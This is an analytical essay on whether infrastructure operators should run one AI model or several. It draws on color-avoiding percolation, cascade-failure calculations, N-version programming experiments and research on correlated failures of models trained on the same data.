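In *Optimal redundancy against disjoint vulnerabilities in networks*, Krause, Danziger and Zlatić (2015) give each node a color that stands for its one vulnerability. Here the color is the AI model that runs the node. Two nodes count as securely connected if, for every color, some path between them avoids all nodes of that color. The path can differ from color to color. If the main and spare routes between two towns each pass through a station that runs model 1, the spare route gives no protection against a flaw in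 model 1. Krause and colleagues call the search for secure connections color-avoiding percolation.

Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Delete all nodes of one color and find the largest cluster among the rest.
2. Put back each deleted node that has a direct link into this cluster.
3. Start again with the full network and do the same for every other color.
4. Keep the nodes that appear in all the resulting sets.

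The second step treats the two end nodes as working even when their own color fails. Without this exemption, the final set would always be empty, because every node fails when its color does. The method therefore measures whether routes between nodes exist, and a high score doesn't mean that most nodes would keep working.

The algorithm is a shortcut for finding these sets. Fekete, Molontay and Varga prove in *Complexity of finding color-avoiding connected components* (2026) that finding all of them exactly is NP-complete when the end nodes are exempt, so no known exact method is fast for every network. The shortcut is usually good enough in large networks. Krause and colleagues found that a single large set contained nearly all securely connected pairs, both in random graphs of 100,000 nodes and in a map of the internet.

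For a random graph with mean degree k and two equally common models, the share of securely connected nodes follows from a short calculation. Deleting one model leaves a random graph with mean degree k/2. Let x be the chance that a node has a link into the giant component of what is left. Then

x = 1 − e^(−kx/2).

A securely connected node needs such a link after either deletion. Its neighbours that run model 1 and its neighbours that run model 2 are separate random groups, so the two chances multiply and the share is x². For k = 4, x is 0.797 and the share is 63%. With more models the calculation is longer, because one neighbour can help to avoid several colors:

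| Equally common models | Securely connected nodes, k = 4 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 4 | 83% |
| 10 | 88% |
| Unlimited | 90% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few models. When nothing fails, 98% of the nodes are connected. Even an unlimited number of models doesn't reach that figure, because a node with only one link into the giant component always depends on the model that runs the neighbour at the other end of that link.

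For C equally common models, deleting one leaves a mean degree of k(C − 1)/C, which has to exceed 1. Secure connection across the network therefore requires a mean degree above

k = C/(C − 1),

which is 2 for two models and 1.5 for three. Just above this threshold the secure share is tiny, since it grows with the distance from the threshold raised to the power C.

Sparse networks gain much less from variety than the table suggests. The Polish grid in the blackout study has about 2.43 links per bus. In a random graph with that mean degree, 88% of nodes are connected, but only 11% are securely connected with two models and 36% with three. A real grid isn't a random graph, so these figures suggest only that a second model may protect few routes where links are scarce.

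Unequal shares also weaken the protection. In Krause, Danziger and Zlatić (2016), *Color-avoiding percolation*, the most common colors determine the threshold, and rare ones have little effect on it. With two models at k = 4, the secure share is 63% if each runs half the nodes, but 29% if one runs 70% of them.

Kadović, Krause and colleagues (2018), in *Bond and site color-avoiding percolation in scale free networks*, add random failures to the failure of a whole color. If r is the share of the most common color, the surviving fraction that the network needs rises from p_c to

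p_c/(1 − r).

With k = 4, requiring secure connection lowers the tolerable random loss from 75% to 62.5% if three models have equal shares, and to 50% if two do. If three models have shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, the limit is 37.5%, so a region with three suppliers can be less well protected than a region with two.

Krause and colleagues applied their method to the internet as mapped up to December 2013. They colored each of 49,743 routers by its country of registration and assumed that every country spies on its own routers but shares nothing with the others. About 53% of the routers could split a message into parts and send them along different routes so that no country saw every part. The share was 89% for routers registered in Russia but 25% for those in the United States, partly because American routers are densely connected to one another. Eavesdropping leaves a router running, so the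 result concerns privacy rather than outages. But it suggests that colors in real networks are clustered, and neighboring stations that buy from the same vendor would have the same problem as the American routers.

### One, two or three models in the base case

Color-avoiding percolation considers a single network, whereas the base case has two networks that need each other and collapses once more than 38.6% of the pairs fail. Suppose that every pair of stations runs one of C equally common models, with the same model in both stations and the models scattered at random. Each model fails completely with probability 1% a year, independently of the others. Solving the base-case equation for each number of failed models gives:

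| Models | Chance a year that at least one fails | Share working if exactly one fails | Chance of collapse a year | Expected working share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 0 | 1.00% | 0.947 |
| 2 | 1.99% | 0 | 1.99% | 0.938 |
| 3 | 2.97% | 0.496 | 0.030% | 0.943 |
| 4 | 3.94% | 0.637 | 0.059% | 0.944 |
| 5 | 4.90% | 0.709 | 0.098% | 0.944 |
| 6 | 5.85% | 0.754 | 0.002% | 0.945 |

Adding a second model nearly doubles the chance of collapse, because losing half the pairs is enough to collapse the region and either model's failure would now do that. With three models, a single failure stops a third of the pairs, and about half of the system keeps working. That happens in about 3% of years. A collapse needs at least two failures in the same year, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. This estimate is cautious because it counts two failures as simultaneous even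 if they come months apart.

Four or five models are worse than three by this measure. Two failures stop 50% of the pairs with four models and 40% with five, both above the limit, and there are more ways for two models to fail than with three. The system needs at least six models to survive two failures. The difference between five and six depends on the exact threshold of 38.6%, so it is a poor basis for choosing the number of vendors. The more useful rule is that no model should run more than 38.6% of the pairs, which requires at least three models.

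If a region can get only two models, unequal shares are safer than equal ones. With shares of 65% and 35%, the failure of the smaller model leaves 46% of the system working, and the chance of collapse stays at 1% instead of rising to 2%. For secure routes, however, equal shares were better.

The example also relies on both stations in a pair running the same model. If operators choose the models for substations and pumping stations separately, the failure of one of three models leaves only (2/3)², or 44%, of the pairs intact, and the base case collapses. Each network can then lose at most 21.7% of its nodes, so the region needs at least five models to survive the loss of one.

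So far the models have had no flaws in common. Suppose that, in addition, a flaw shared by all three stops every pair with probability 0.1% a year. It could come from a common software library or from a situation that no model can handle. Chen's finding that 67 models all failed on some of the same problems makes such a flaw hard to rule out. The chance of collapse with three models becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000298 ≈ 0.0013,

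or 0.13% a year. The shared flaw now accounts for 77% of it, although it is only a tenth as frequent as the failure of any one model. Doubling the number of models to six would lower the chance of collapse only to about 0.10%. Beyond three models, the money would be better spent on finding what the models have in common.

### Whether different designs fail separately

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. If the versions fail independently, the majority will almost never be wrong.

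*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on the same million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a program they had checked extensively.

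The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, we would expect about 127 cases with two or more failures, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code that repeats the calculation.

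About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others had overlooked one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a line. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so having different teachers had not prevented these faults. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and that testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

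Their counts of joint failures can be used to estimate how often at least two out of three randomly chosen programs fail on the same case, which is closer to the example with three models. This happens about 37 times in a million, compared with 702 for an average single program and about one if failures were independent. Three programs were therefore about 19 times better than one, but more than 30 times worse than they would have been with independent failures.

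Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson, by contrast, didn't think ambiguity had caused their common faults.

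Using different programming languages helped very little. The Shape of Code counts between 424 and 426 joint failures within each language. Since there were only 429 cases in total, two or more programs in every language must have failed on at least 416 of them.

Voting among three of the AI-written programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 in a million. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The others failed about 416 times each on average, roughly as often as a single program, presumably because two of their programs had the same bug. An operator could therefore gain more by testing which models share faults before buying than by simply buying more models.

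Both experiments concern short programs written to one specification, and Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not extend to other applications. An AI model that controls a pumping station learns its behaviour from data, which is another possible source of shared failure. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask in *Monoculture Robust Learning* whether a developer with a single data set can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same input.

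Cohen and colleagues' answer depends on why a model fails. If the data contain no example of some rare situation, every model trained on them may get it wrong, and training more models doesn't help. Suppose a dangerous combination of readings occurs once in 10,000 records. A data set of 10,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, and a data set of 50,000 has a 0.7% chance. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing the chance of a joint failure to γ multiplies the data needed by a factor proportional to log(1/γ).

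A failure may also come from the random choices made during training, such as the order in which a model sees the examples. In that case, training again on the same data can help. Cohen and colleagues show this for learners whose prediction on a given input rarely changes when the data are redrawn but the random choices stay the same. If ρ is the probability of such a change and q is a single model's error rate on the input, then k models all fail with probability at most

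(2q + √ρ)^k.

With q = 5% and ρ = 1%, the bound for three models is 0.8%. In this example, the theorem guarantees the bound for 90% of data sets, but not for those that are unluckily composed. Making ρ smaller requires much more data.

A simpler method is to split the data and train each model on its own part. Each model then learns from less data, but the models no longer have the same gaps. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier result that two models trained on separate halves of the data can have a lower joint error rate than one model trained on all of it. The result assumes that decisions are yes-or-no and that some available rule is always right. In practice, AI vendors' training data probably overlap, and an operator can't separate them afterwards.

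### The case for a single model

Using several models has drawbacks. One widely used model gets more testing per vendor, its users find its faults sooner, and one patch repairs every copy. Staff learn the quirks of one system instead of three. Schneier on Security's *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) argues that one operating system secured by experts is far safer than two configured by less expert staff. It adds that a second product brings little of the diversity found in nature, and that "two is little better than one". In the base case, two models are worse than one, at least if they are equally common.

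The base case also supports the argument for one model, because the expected working share in the table is higher for one model, at 0.947, than for any other number up to six. With three models, a third of the pairs fail in about 3% of years, and the cascade turns each such failure into a loss of half the system. With one model, everything fails together, but only in 1% of years. An operator who cares only about average losses should therefore buy one model, even if it is no more reliable than the alternatives.

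Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, also argue that a monoculture is a sensible defence against malicious software, provided it is combined with automated diversity. In ordinary software, for example, a tool can rearrange each copy's layout in memory so that an attack built for one copy fails on the next, while all copies still do the same job. The equivalent for AI is less clear. Rearranging memory wouldn't stop a hostile message that exploits what the model has learned, or an honest mistake in a heat wave, because every copy would still reach the same decision.

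Opponents reply that keeping a monoculture safe takes a lot of resources. Geer (2003), in *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, compares monoculture in computing with farming, where single-crop fields need ever more energy and fertiliser. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology blog, adds that widely used products attract more attacks and spread infections faster.

The extra attacks change the comparison between one model and several. Suppose that the probability of a successful attack on a model is proportional to its share of the pairs, and is 1% a year for a model that runs everything. Two models then have a 0.5% chance each, and the chance of collapse is again about 1%, so having two models is no longer worse than having one. With three models, the chance of collapse is about 0.003%. That assumes separate attackers, since someone who wanted to bring down the region could attack two models at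 once.

Sharing an algorithm can also lower the quality of decisions when nothing unusual happens. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms choose in random order. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the next candidate in the same ranking, including any mistake in it, whereas a second firm that makes its own ranking judges the remaining candidates afresh.

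Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by adopting the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither adopted it. This paradox disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. The result also depends on firms competing for the same candidates, and two pumping stations don't compete like this. But the conflict between a sensible choice for each buyer and a good outcome for all of them still applies.

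Three utilities that each run a third of the base case's pairs would face that conflict. Suppose three models are on sale that fail independently, at rates of 1%, 1.2% and 1.5% a year. Each utility, considering only its own stations, would choose the first model, and the region would collapse with probability 1% a year. If each took a different model, the probability would be about 0.045%, or 22 times lower. But one utility would have to accept a model that fails 50% more often than the best one, mostly for the benefit of its neighbours, and it has little reason to do that without a rule or a payment. Splitting one model's copies into segments would not replace using different models, because a faulty update reaches every segment.

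### The failure rates to compare

A planner deciding between one model and three should compare the single model's failure rate with the rate at which at least two of the three would fail together. Concentrating all testing on one model makes a collapse less likely only if it brings that model's failure rate below this joint rate. Vendors usually compare one model's failure rate with another's instead.

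The improvement needed depends on how independent the three models are. The table starts with models that each fail in 1% of years, or 1.1% with the shared flaw from the earlier example. For the two experiments, it uses each experiment's ratio of joint failures to single-program failures.

| Basis for the joint failure rate | At least two of three fail | Improvement the single model needs |
|---|---|---|
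| Independent failures | 0.03% a year | 34 times |
| Knight and Leveson's programs | 0.05% | 19 times |
| Shared flaw at 0.1% a year | 0.13% | 8.5 times |
| AI-written programs of Ron and colleagues | 0.34% | 3 times |

A threefold improvement through better testing is quite possible, but a 34-fold one seems unlikely. The case for using several models is therefore strong if they are close to independent, and weak if they share faults as often as the AI-written programs did. The rows based on experiments are only rough guides, because the experiments measured failures per test case, not failures per year.

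Splitting a fixed testing budget among three models can still lower the chance of collapse. Suppose a model with a third of the testing fails three times as often. If a single model with the full budget fails with probability q a year, two or more of the three independent models fail with a probability of roughly 27q². Three models therefore have a lower chance of collapse when q is below about 4%. A shared flaw would weaken this argument too, and a smaller budget for each model might leave more shared flaws undiscovered.

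The planner also has to decide how much worse a collapse is than a partial loss, because using one model gives a lower average loss when failure rates are equal. In the example with independent failures, three models are better if losing the whole system at once is more than about 1.5 times as bad as losing the same number of stations over several partial outages. That is a reasonable assumption for power and water.

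The joint failure rate is hard to establish. An operator would need about 10,000 years without a joint failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.03% a year. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at very low failure rates, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

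Testing whether models share failures is more practical. An operator could collect the inputs, data feeds and operating conditions that have stopped one model and test the others on them. Suppose concentrating testing on a single model would lower its failure rate from 1% to 0.1% a year. Using that model would then cause fewer collapses than using three ordinary ones if more than about 3% of the events that stop one of the three also stop any given other. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, when one program failed, any given other also failed 1.8% of the time, compared with an average failure rate of 0.07% across all cases.
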